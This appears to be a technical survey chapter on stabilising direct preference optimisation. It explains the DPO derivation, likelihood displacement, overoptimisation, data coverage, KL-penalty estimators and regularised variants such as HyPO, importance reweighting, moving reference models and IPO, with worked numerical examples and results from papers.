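# Surrogate regularisers for stabilising direct preference optimisation

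## What direct preference optimisation fits, and how it goes wrong

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict the judgements, then train the language model by trial and error to produce answers that score well. DPO replaces both stages with ordinary supervised training on a fixed set of judged answers, which needs much less computation.

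RLHF explicitly penalises drift from the starting model. DPO's derivation assumes the same penalty, but the resulting loss restrains the model far less than one might expect, and the answers that judges preferred often become less probable during training. Researchers have responded with many extra terms and altered losses. Their effects depend on what the original loss fails to constrain, so the derivation is worth following line by line.

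### From comparisons to a loss

Each entry in the training file is a preference pair: a prompt x, a preferred response y_w that a person or a strong model judged better, and a rejected response y_l. To turn such judgements into something a computer can fit, Rafailov and colleagues assume the Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

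P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

A difference of zero means even odds, and a difference of 1.2 means that y_w wins about 77% of the time.

The next ingredient is the goal of RLHF. Call a model a policy when the point is that it assigns a probability π(y|x) to each response. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

(average reward of π's own responses) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

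Here π_ref is the frozen reference model, usually the starting checkpoint. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from π. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as π moves weight onto responses that were improbable under the reference model. The coefficient β sets how strongly this drift is penalised. The penalty matters because a learned reward is accurate only near the responses it was trained on, and because without the penalty the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

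This problem has an exact solution. Define

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x), with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The partition function Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The RLHF objective rearranges to β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_r), where π_r is the reference model reweighted towards responses with high reward. The policy π appears only in the second term, and a KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two arguments are the same, so the optimal policy is π_r.

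Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, since the sum runs over every possible response. The step that makes DPO work is to solve for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log [π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. The reward of y_w contributes + β log Z(x) and the reward of y_l contributes − β log Z(x). Both responses answer the same prompt, so the two terms are equal and cancel. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can evaluate. Replace π_r with the model in training, π_θ, take the negative logarithm, and the result is the DPO loss:

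L = −log σ(β · [log π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

Each of the two logarithms is a log-ratio, the change in a response's log-probability since the start of training. The bracket is the margin, the preferred response's log-ratio minus the rejected one's. A training step pushes the log-probability of y_w up and that of y_l down, both with weight β σ(−β × margin). This weight is largest for pairs the model ranks wrongly and shrinks as the margin grows, but it never reaches zero.

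Rafailov and colleagues prove that the change of variables loses no generality, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. Apart from a constant for each prompt, which affects neither preferences nor the best policy, every reward function corresponds to exactly one policy. The theorem establishes what the formula can represent, but not whether training on a finite set of preference pairs will find the right policy. Early tests were encouraging. On summaries of Reddit posts, judged by GPT-4, a 6-billion-parameter model trained with DPO beat the human-written summary about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm.

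### Three responses and one comparison

Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) use a small example in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* to show what is lost in the cancellation. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, to which the reference model gives probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The training data contains a single pair, in which the judge preferred B to A, and C was never judged. With β = 1, we can compare two policies, P1 and P2, that training might produce.

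| Policy | A | B | C | Log-ratio of A | Log-ratio of B | Margin | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| P1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.693 | 0.511 | 1.204 | 0.262 |
| P2 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.86 | −2.303 | −1.099 | 1.204 | 0.262 |

P1 is the sensible outcome because probability moves from the loser to the winner and C stays where it was. Under P2, the winner has lost two thirds of its probability, and 86% of the answers will be C. The DPO loss is the same for both because it depends only on the ratio of B to A, which is 2.5 in each case. Three probabilities that sum to one have two degrees of freedom, and one comparison can fix only one of them.

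P2 is consistent with the KL-regularised derivation. Working backwards through the reward formula shows that P2 is the exact optimum for a reward function that assigns −2.30 to A, −1.10 to B and 1.05 to C. This reward function agrees with the only judgement in the file, but it also ranks C far above both judged responses. A KL penalty computed on the finished policies would distinguish P1 (0.117) from P2 (0.704), but DPO never computes one.

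The loss allows P2, but training may not lead there. If the model had a separate adjustable score for each response, with a softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities) on top, the DPO gradient would raise B's score, lower A's by the same amount and leave C's unchanged. By the time the margin reached 1.204, the probabilities would be roughly A 0.21, B 0.51 and C 0.28, which is nearly P1. Real language models don't have separate scores like these. All responses share one set of parameters, so an update computed from two of them also shifts the others.

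### Likelihood displacement

Real training runs do drift in P2's direction. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, gave this its usual name, likelihood displacement. The loss falls and the margin grows, but the preferred responses end with a lower average log-probability than they began with. Because probabilities sum to one, other responses must become more likely. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

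Earlier papers had attributed the fall in the preferred response's probability to limited model capacity, long responses, training on many examples, or the supervised training that usually precedes DPO. Razin and colleagues tested a simpler setting that removed most of these factors. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with one-token answers, and first fine-tuned OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on the preferred tokens. Then they ran DPO on a single random prompt, repeating each setting ten times with different prompts. The preferred token's probability dropped by between 0.21 and 0.96. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and the tokens that gained notably were other spellings of yes, which is harmless. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85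 to 0.01, and one of the tokens that gained was "Yes". Results were similar for base models without the initial supervised training.

Their second experiment shows the damage this can do. The researchers trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests more reliably. For each prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests, they sampled two responses from the model being trained, and a judge model labelled each as a refusal or not. Refusals counted as preferred, and a reward model broke ties. DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on held-out prompts. The training rewarded only refusals, so a trade-off with helpfulness cannot explain the result. The likely cause is the data. Both responses were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, so most pairs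 taught the model to favour one refusal over another, much like "No" over "Never".

Those were small models from 2024. Later work has also found the effect, though mostly on models that are also small or old. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, trained Pythia-410M on a public set of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell by 11.90 and that of the rejected ones by 26.35, so both became far less likely even though the margin between them grew by 14.45. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests an extreme case, with 1,000 passes over 100 pairs on GPT-2 Medium. The average log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3, and that of the rejected ones from −258.9 to −436.9. The pattern also appears in the vision-language experiments of *ACPO* (2026), where the preferred response's log-ratio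 rose briefly under standard DPO and then declined steadily.

A fall of 60 log units is usually spread unevenly across a response's tokens. Im and colleagues measured per-token log-ratios in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO and found most between −2.5 and 2.5, while the lowest in a response was typically near −10. A handful of tokens accounts for much of the fall, which helps explain how a model can write better answers while the measured probability of good answers goes down.

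### Why the preferred response loses probability

Several proposed explanations differ on where the lost probability should end up, so they can be tested against each other to some extent.

Razin and colleagues blame pairs whose two responses are too alike. A model scores each next token by taking the dot product of two vectors: a hidden embedding, which encodes the text so far, and the token's unembedding. For one-token answers, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding along the unembedding of y_w minus the unembedding of y_l. If y_w is "No" and y_l is "Never", the subtraction removes what their unembeddings share. When they share a lot, the remaining direction may point mostly away from "No", and tokens whose unembeddings lie in that direction score higher, even if they mean the opposite of "No".

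For longer responses the same analysis leads to a measure of similarity, the centred hidden embedding similarity or CHES score. Write H_w for the sum of the hidden embeddings along the preferred response and H_l for the sum along the rejected one. Then

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

The CHES score predicts well which pairs do damage, although the theory behind it treats hidden embeddings as if training could adjust each one freely, and follows the gradient in the limit of tiny steps. Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, by CHES score, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained on each set separately. In all three models, sets with higher scores did more to lower the preferred responses' log-probability, and the lowest-scoring set raised it. Ranking by edit distance, which an earlier paper had suggested, predicted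 nothing useful. High raw scores tend to go with rejected responses that are longer than the preferred ones, so the raw score partly measures length. In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall in refusals, and raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised loss did.

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, look instead at the downward push on the rejected response. They found that every response they tracked, including rewordings of the preferred one, lost probability during DPO. In a softmax, lowering one option's log-probability raises the scores of all the others in proportion to their current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most and increases its lead over the rest. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. For logistic regression, they prove that the rejected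 option must fall and that the most probable of the others must rise. Options with low probability usually fall too, and the effect tends to be worse when the model's distribution is sharply peaked or when the rejected response was improbable to begin with. The last condition is common because many training files contain responses written by people or by other models.

The proof considers only the downward push, but DPO always pairs it with an upward push on the preferred response. When both responses are single tokens following the same prompt, the parts of the two pushes that would lift the bystanders cancel exactly. Squeezing therefore cannot explain the "No" and "Never" runs, so similarity must explain them. Longer responses diverge after a few words, so the pushes apply in different contexts and the cancellation fails. Ren and Sutherland say the effect becomes more complicated in realistic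 settings.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) make a related argument in *3D-Properties*. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and find that as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its gradient explodes while the preferred response's gradient shrinks. Training then does little except suppress the rejected response, and probability spreads to responses that were never in the data. In a toy network with four prompts and ten responses, the preferred responses likewise gained probability at first, then lost it while the unseen ones gained. The imbalance looks smaller when the gradient is taken with respect to log-probabilities, which is how a softmax model receives it, because the two coefficients are then always equal and opposite and shrink together.

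Measurements from larger models suggest that probability is squeezed onto the most likely output rather than dispersed. In Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia run, the most likely output gained 5.85 log units while unrelated responses lost 27.55. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) also reports that probability concentrated on the single most likely sequence, while preferred and unseen responses both became less likely. Yan and colleagues' toy experiment had only two unseen responses per prompt, too few to distinguish the two outcomes clearly.

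Im and colleagues trace the problem to the cancellation of Z(x). Shifting both log-ratios by the same amount leaves the margin unchanged, so the loss does not penalise a fall shared by both responses. In the three-response example, the pair A and B holds 0.7 of the probability under the reference model and under P1, but only 0.14 under P2, and the loss does not reflect this difference. The cancellation seems to allow the other explanations to operate rather than compete with them. Similar responses and the softmax push down the preferred response's probability, and nothing in the loss counteracts this.

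### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation differs from displacement in that it concerns the quality of answers rather than their probabilities. The answers get worse while the training objective keeps improving. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for RLHF in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges, trained a second reward model on its labels, and tracked the gold score as they optimised against the imperfect copy. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was not obvious that the same thing would happen. The original DPO paper reports a slight decline late in one of its curves and raises overoptimisation as a possible explanation.

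Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that this does happen, and early in training. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO, which has a squared loss, and SLiC, which has a hinge loss. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose as the KL divergence from the reference model increased, then fell as it increased further. With a small β, which restrains the model only weakly, most runs peaked after the first quarter of a single pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model and declined soonest, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

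Someone watching such a run would have had trouble noticing the problem, because neither the loss nor the share of pairs the model ranked correctly was strongly related to the win rate once model size was held fixed. These models are old, and GPT-4 is an imperfect judge, but the same study found similar curves with Gemma2-2B and on dialogue data.

Im and colleagues treat displacement as a manifestation of overoptimisation, but the relationship looks less simple in the Pythia runs. When the reference model has already had supervised training on the preferred responses, those responses are roughly samples from it, and their average log-ratio is close to −KL(π_ref‖π_θ). That quantity cannot be positive, so a model that changes at all will tend to show a fall. When the researchers plotted win rate against the size of the fall, they found the same hump as before. Summaries improved up to a point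 while the preferred responses lost probability, then got worse as the fall grew larger. In the refusal experiment, by contrast, the displacement did direct harm. A remedy that keeps the preferred response's probability high therefore does not necessarily prevent overoptimisation, and it may hold back changes that would have helped.

### Coverage and surrogate regularisers

P2 goes wrong on a response that is absent from the file. In the theory of learning from fixed data, this is a lack of coverage. Coverage is how well the responses in the data represent those that a given model would produce. Theorists usually measure it by comparing how often the model gives each response with how often the data contain it. The one-pair file covers a policy that nearly always answers B, but not P2, most of whose answers are C. Real files have a similar limitation. Rafailov and colleagues point out in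 the overoptimisation study that these files contain only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts and responses. They therefore cannot cover every policy that training might reach.

A single-policy guarantee is an error bound that compares the trained model with one chosen policy and requires the data to cover only that policy. In the example, the chosen policy could be the one that nearly always answers B. The bound would then guarantee that, given enough pairs, the trained model is at most slightly worse than this policy, however good or bad C is. A method that moves probability onto C without evidence in C's favour cannot achieve this. P1 and P2 have the same DPO loss, so minimising that loss does not rule out such a move. Any bound for plain DPO therefore needs a stronger assumption, typically that the data also cover C.

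A surrogate regulariser is a term added to an offline preference loss, or a change to the form of that loss, that either takes the place of the KL penalty or constrains the model in ways the penalty does not. Offline training uses a fixed dataset and samples no new responses from the model. The definition is broad enough to cover both a supervised loss on the preferred response and a different measure of divergence from the reference model.

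The literature has no agreed name for this family of methods. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, classify changes of divergence under "constraint mechanism". Im and colleagues use the term "regularisation", and Mouiche and Bahi use "gating". The problem also has more than one name. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) calls it probability displacement, while *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) keeps Razin and colleagues' term. The survey also says that DPO's KL constraint enters implicitly, through the reference model. This is true of the derivation, but the KL divergences of P1 and P2 from the reference model differ by a factor of six, even though both policies have the same reference model and the same loss.

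## The explicit KL penalty toward a reference model

The KL penalty in RLHF is the natural standard for judging its substitutes. It averages log-ratios over the trained model's own responses. There are far too many possible responses to list, so developers estimate the average from a sample. The sample has to come from the current model, so they have to keep generating text throughout training.

In the three-response example, sampling from P2 reveals its shift toward C. C makes up 86% of P2's samples and has a log-ratio of log(0.86/0.3), or 1.05. It contributes 0.906 to the KL divergence, and A and B together contribute −0.202, so the total is 0.704, compared with 0.117 for P1. DPO trains only on A and B, so its loss never includes C's contribution.

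Adding the penalty changes which policy is best. The DPO loss for this pair has no minimum, because it keeps falling as A's probability approaches zero. With a KL penalty of coefficient 1, the total is lowest when the probabilities are roughly 0.14 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.36 for C, which is close to P1.

Reversing the arguments of the KL divergence would avoid sampling from the trained model. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that KL(π_ref‖π_θ) is an average over the reference model's responses, which developers can collect once, before training. But a response that the reference model produces once in a million tries will almost never appear in that collection, even if the trained model now produces it constantly.

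### Estimating the gradient

Training needs the penalty's gradient as well as its value, and the obvious way of getting it fails. Suppose a programmer averages the log-ratios of a batch of samples and lets the software differentiate the result. The reference model is frozen, so what remains is the average of ∇ log π_θ(y|x) over the model's own samples. That average is zero, because it equals the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities, which is always one. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) warns that this version merely adds noise to training. It overlooks the fact that changing the parameters also changes which responses the model produces. The correct gradient is the average of

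(log-ratio of y) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x)

A descent step along it pushes down responses whose log-ratios are above average.

A simple remedy is to differentiate half the squared log-ratio, which gives this product. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) proves that the resulting gradient is correct on average when the samples come from the current model, even though the average of the half-squares is not the KL divergence. Another popular estimate has the right value on average, but its gradient is that of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π_θ).

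Large training runs often generate responses in batches, so some samples come from a slightly older version of the model. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) corrects for this by reweighting the old samples. It also reduces noise by replacing each sampled token's log-ratio with the exact average over all possible next tokens at that position.

### What β does in DPO

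DPO inherits β from the RLHF objective, where it sets the strength of the KL penalty, but in the DPO loss β only multiplies the margin. If judges prefer y_w to y_l 77% of the time, the best-fitting margin is 1.2/β, which is 1.2 when β is 1. When β is 0.1, the margin is 12, which means that the ratio between the two probabilities has changed by a factor of about 160,000. Raising β therefore reduces the best-fitting change.

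β does not affect where the probability goes. P1 and P2 have the same margin, so their losses are equal at every β. Most preference datasets contain each pair only once, with a single label, and on such a pair β affects only how soon the gradient fades. At a margin of 5, the gradient weight is 0.007 with β = 1 and 0.038 with β = 0.1, so the gradient fades later with the smaller β. A KL penalty would pull back a model that has already moved too far, but this loss does not do so at either value of β.

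### The coverage each method needs

Song and colleagues work out how well the data must cover possible responses for DPO and RLHF to have guarantees. They assume that the judged responses come from the reference model, that true rewards are bounded, and that training succeeds on the data. For DPO, success means that the reward implied by the trained model has a mean squared error of at most ε on the reference model's responses.

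DPO then needs global coverage, which means there is a number C such that no policy gives any response more than C times its probability under the reference model. If C exists, DPO's shortfall on the RLHF objective is at most of order C√ε. A policy can put all its probability on one response, so C must be at least one divided by the reference probability of the rarest response. This minimum is 3.3 in the three-response example, but it is enormous for real answers, which are hundreds of tokens long.

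Their counterexample shows how DPO can fail without global coverage. The reference model splits its probability between two responses and gives a third none. If DPO's implied reward is too low by √ε on both of the first two, the trained model gives each of them e^(−√ε/β) times its ideal probability, and the third response receives the remainder. With β = 0.1 and a reward error of 0.01, the third response receives 9.5% of the probability. The KL divergence is then infinite, since the reference model never produces that response. Actual language models give every response some probability, so the divergence would be finite, but the example still shows how a small β magnifies a small reward error on the data into a large shift away from it.

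RLHF avoids this if the learned reward stays between −R and R, which developers can ensure by clipping it. The best policy's log-ratio is r/β − log Z, and neither term can exceed R/β in size, so its KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β. The data then need to cover only policies within that divergence. The error bound has the same form, with C replaced by a constant that is never larger and may be much smaller. This constant can still grow exponentially with the permitted divergence, and Song and colleagues suspect that KL is too weak to yield a single-policy guarantee.

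### Adding the penalty to DPO

If the missing KL term is the problem, one can add it back, as Song and colleagues do in Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). Each training step computes the DPO loss on a batch of stored pairs, samples new responses from the current model, and adds λ times the estimated KL divergence, using the correct gradient. The new responses need no labels, so HyPO requires neither a judge nor a reward model.

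The theory covers a slightly different procedure, which minimises the DPO loss among policies whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most 2R/β. Its guarantee matches RLHF's, provided the implied reward is accurate on the data. In practice nobody knows the right R, so the experiments use a fixed λ chosen by hand.

The tests used Pythia for summarising Reddit posts and Llama-3-8B-Instruct for general chat, both now old models. GPT-4 models judged the summaries and the AlpacaEval 2.0 answers, and the AlpacaEval scores reported here are corrected for length.

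| Test | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B, summary win rate | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B, KL from reference | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B, summary win rate | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B, KL from reference | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, MT-Bench score | 7.75 | 8.09 |
| Llama-3-8B, training time | 3 hours | 18 hours |

The summarisation experiment gives cleaner evidence than the chat experiment. Divergence fell by 40% for the smaller model and 29% for the larger, although λ was only 0.0001. At that setting, a divergence of 45 adds 0.0045 to a loss that starts at 0.693. The penalty also slowed the drift when the researchers trained for five passes instead of one. Each win rate is based on three runs, and the smaller model's win rates varied by about 2.5 points between runs. HyPO's win rates remained below those published for PPO. In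 the chat experiment, HyPO also included a penalty on length, so the KL term may not be solely responsible for the results. HyPO's MT-Bench score there only matched the 8.10 that the model scored before training.

A KL penalty limits total drift but does not specifically protect the preferred response. Song and colleagues give an example in which such protection would be a mistake. Three responses lie along a line in the model's feature space, with the best at one end, and in the only comparison, the middle one is preferred to the worst. Learning from this pair moves probability towards the good end, so the unseen best response gains probability while both judged responses lose it. This likelihood displacement improves the model, but only because the features are informative. Song and colleagues note that without informative features, DPO can just as easily raise the probability of a bad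 response.

### Reweighting stored pairs

Sampling made chat training six times slower. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, try to achieve a similar effect with stored pairs alone. They multiply each pair's loss by an importance weight:

w = [π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] · [π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]

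Each pair is weighted by how likely the current model is to produce it relative to the reference model. Averaged over enough pairs from the reference model, the weighted loss equals the DPO loss on pairs from the current model. Nguyen and colleagues expect this to restrain the model more strongly, because DPO's loss contains a hidden squared penalty whose gradient matches that of the KL penalty only for responses from the current model. Their proof assumes that the two models can produce exactly the same set of responses.

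A finite file limits what reweighting can do. In the three-response example, w is 0.83 under P1 and 0.03 under P2, so a model that has reached P2 almost stops learning from the pair. But nothing moves probability back from C, which is still absent from the file. Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping and found that the average weight fell during training. Their gradient result also treats the weights as constants. Differentiating through the weights would push probability away from both judged responses, because the weighted loss is 0.218 under P1 and only 0.009 under P2.

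Each weight is a product of ratios over every token, so a few pairs can dominate training. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weights, although their printed formula has a maximum where a cap requires a minimum. They tested the method on Llama-3.2-3B, using a fixed reward model instead of human judges to score summaries of Reddit posts. At β = 0.01, DPO and most of the regularised alternatives peaked after 30–40% of the training data and then declined. The reweighted version kept improving or levelled off, and its KL divergence settled at about 30. At β = 0.1, it moved further from the reference model than the other methods and still scored higher, so tighter restraint cannot explain its advantage there.

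On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred the method's answers to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, against 71.1% for DPO. The method's AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate was 6.3%, compared with 5.8% for DPO and 6.9% for χPO, which adds a chi-squared divergence. The gains over DPO are modest but require no new samples.

### When the reference model prefers the rejected response

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, argue that the reference model, treated so far as safe to stay close to, is often a poor guide. They call a pair pessimistic if the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. The pair in the three-response example is pessimistic, since the reference model gives the rejected response A a probability of 0.4 and the preferred response B a probability of 0.3.

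On such pairs, DPO's gradient can shrink before the model ranks the preferred response above the rejected one. Suppose the reference model's log-probability for the preferred response is 3 below that for the rejected one, and training has narrowed the gap to 1. The margin is then 2, so with β = 1 the gradient weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.12, although the rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely as the preferred one. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction.

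An explicit KL penalty would not correct this. If judges prefer y_w 88% of the time, the difference in reward is 2, and the exact optimum of the RLHF objective leaves the gap at 1, the same value at which DPO's margin fits the judgements. The objection therefore applies to both the KL penalty and DPO's approximation of it. Choosing a better reference model helps only partly. About 45% of pairs in UltraFeedback were pessimistic even under a reference model trained with SimPO, a preference method that uses no reference model. Some of these pairs may reflect length more than judgement, since a longer response usually has a lower total log-probability.

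The proposed fix, Hybrid-DPO (HyPO), changes DPO only by setting the reference model's log-probability gap to zero whenever it is negative. In a matched test on Llama-3-8B, the HyPO model ordered 60.4% of evaluation pairs correctly, compared with 55.9% for the DPO model, and won 55.9% of direct comparisons between the two.

The larger headline gains also reflect a stronger reference model and a fixed extra margin. Across four AlpacaEval scores for Llama-3 models, the full recipe beat DPO by an average of 8.9 points, or 4.7 without these two additions. However, when the judge's label is wrong and the reference model correctly favours the other response, standard DPO reduces its updates sooner, while Hybrid-DPO keeps training the model towards the error.

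### Moving the reference model or fading the penalty

Another approach is to update the reference model during training. In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024) either blend the trained model's parameters into the reference model at every step or copy them at fixed intervals. A full copy resets the margin to zero and the gradient's weight to its starting value. They suspect that DPO gets stuck because the curvature of its loss vanishes as the margin grows, which makes an early fall in the preferred response's probability hard to reverse.

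On a Llama-3-8B model that had already had supervised training, length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 scores rose from 18.2% with DPO to 27.3% with blending and 27.7% with copying. The gain was only about three points when training started from the Instruct version. On Pythia-2.8B, across several values of β, models with a moving reference performed better than DPO models at the same large KL divergence from the original model, and their performance peaked at a larger divergence. Changing β alone did not produce this result. Distance from the original model is therefore an imperfect measure of harm.

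A moving reference can nevertheless remove the original safeguard. Each update may be small while the total drift grows without limit. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, separate the two kinds of restraint by penalising

α KL(π‖π_0) + (1 − α) KL(π‖π_t)

where π_0 is the initial model and π_t is the latest version. They prove that this has the same effect as one KL penalty toward a blend proportional to π_0^α · π_t^(1−α). If π_0 is the reference model in the three-response example, π_t is P1 and α is 0.5, the blend is A 0.29, B 0.40 and C 0.31. The anchor has moved partway towards the improved policy.

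He and colleagues first added the two penalties to PPO, which normally limits each update by clipping and penalises divergence only from π_0. On a helpfulness task, the share of answers judged better than the initial model's rose from 80.9% to 88.4% without clipping and 90.4% with it. They then built a simpler method that trains on the model's own samples, weighted by reward and by how far each sample's probability has drifted from π_0. Lowering α improved the results until α reached zero, when answers became needlessly long and 8% never reached a proper end. Even a small penalty for diverging from the initial model was therefore useful, at least in this setting. The method needs fresh samples, so it cannot be applied directly to DPO's fixed pairs.

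Graph Direct Preference Optimization (GraphDPO) removes the explicit penalty by the end of training. In *Beyond Pairs*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) sample several answers per prompt from the current model, sort them into levels by correctness, and train each answer to outscore all those on lower levels. They add the average per-token log-ratio as a KL penalty, with a coefficient that rises during warm-up and then decays to zero. The penalty reuses the sampled answers, so it adds little computation. The ranking loss still measures log-ratios against a fixed reference model, but it would reach zero only if the gaps between scores were infinite. The KL term keeps these gaps finite, and once it has faded, they can keep growing until training stops.

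With Qwen3-4B models and eight samples per prompt, GraphDPO without reference solutions scored 92.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 87.1% for DPO. On the harder MATH-500, it scored 87.4% against 82.7%. The ablations varied the number of samples and the use of reference solutions but not the KL schedule, so they do not show that fading the penalty caused the gains. The published penalty is also a plain average of log-ratios. Differentiating this average directly does not restrain the model, so the penalty works only if the code does something more.

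## Squared losses that limit the margin

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) regularises the model without sampling from it. It uses the same stored pairs as DPO but trains the margin towards a fixed value, whereas DPO rewards every increase. IPO is motivated by how DPO behaves when the judges agree on which response is better.

### Unanimous labels

If every judge prefers y_w to y_l, then under the Bradley-Terry model σ(r_w − r_l) must equal 1, which requires an infinite difference in reward. The optimal policy reweights the reference model by exp(r/β), so it gives y_l zero probability whatever β is. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the KL penalty weakens as preferences become more certain.

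The labels in a preference dataset often all agree, even though judges rarely do. If 80% of judges prefer y_w, three chosen at random will all prefer it about half the time, and a single label can't show any disagreement. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) proves that β works as intended when every preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. DPO's optimum then approaches the reference model as β grows and collapses onto the best response as β shrinks. A dataset with one label per pair doesn't meet this condition, because every observed preference probability is 0 or 1.

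In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) consider DPO training when no response appears in two pairs and the model has a separate parameter for each response. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum whenever the probabilities of the rejected responses fall to zero and the preferred responses keep some probability, however small.

RLHF uses the same Bradley-Terry model, so it should have the same problem. Azar and colleagues think it avoids this because developers regularise their reward models, which keeps the rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection.

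### A finite target

Azar and colleagues write a general objective in which a response y from the policy competes with a response y′ from μ, the distribution that produced the data:

(average of Ψ(P(y beats y′))) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

Setting Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)) gives RLHF and DPO, provided the Bradley-Terry model holds. This function has no upper limit, and raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% increases it by as much as raising the probability from 50% to 91%. IPO uses the identity, Ψ(p) = p, so the reward is a response's average chance of winning, which can't exceed 1 and therefore can't overwhelm the KL penalty. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which builds on IPO, gives the same explanation for IPO's advantage over DPO.

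To get a loss from this, write w(y) for the average chance that y wins. The optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/β), so its margin between two responses is (w(y) − w(y′))/β. Nobody knows w(y), but Azar and colleagues prove that the recorded labels can replace it. Each pair enters the loss twice, once as (y_w, y_l) with a target of 1/β and once in reverse with a target of 0. Averaging the two squares gives

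½ [(margin − 1/β)² + margin²] = (margin − 1/(2β))² + a constant

and the IPO loss is the part that depends on the model:

L = (margin − 1/(2β))²

The substitution is correct only on average over many pairs, and the proof requires both responses to be drawn independently from the same distribution.

If the reference model assigns two responses equal probability and the first is always preferred, IPO with β = 1 has a target margin of 0.5, which gives the first response a probability of 62%. With β = 0.1 the target is 5 and the probability is 99.3%, and with β = 10 the probability is 51%. DPO pushes the probability towards 100% in all three cases. In the three-response example with β = 1, IPO would stop at about 0.31 for A and 0.39 for B if C stayed at 0.3.

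When many judges label the same pair and some disagree, the DPO and IPO losses are each minimised at a finite margin. If a share p of the judges prefers y_w, that margin is log(p/(1 − p))/β under DPO and (2p − 1)/(2β) under IPO.

| Share preferring y_w | Best margin, DPO | Best margin, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41/β | 0.10/β |
| 77% | 1.21/β | 0.27/β |
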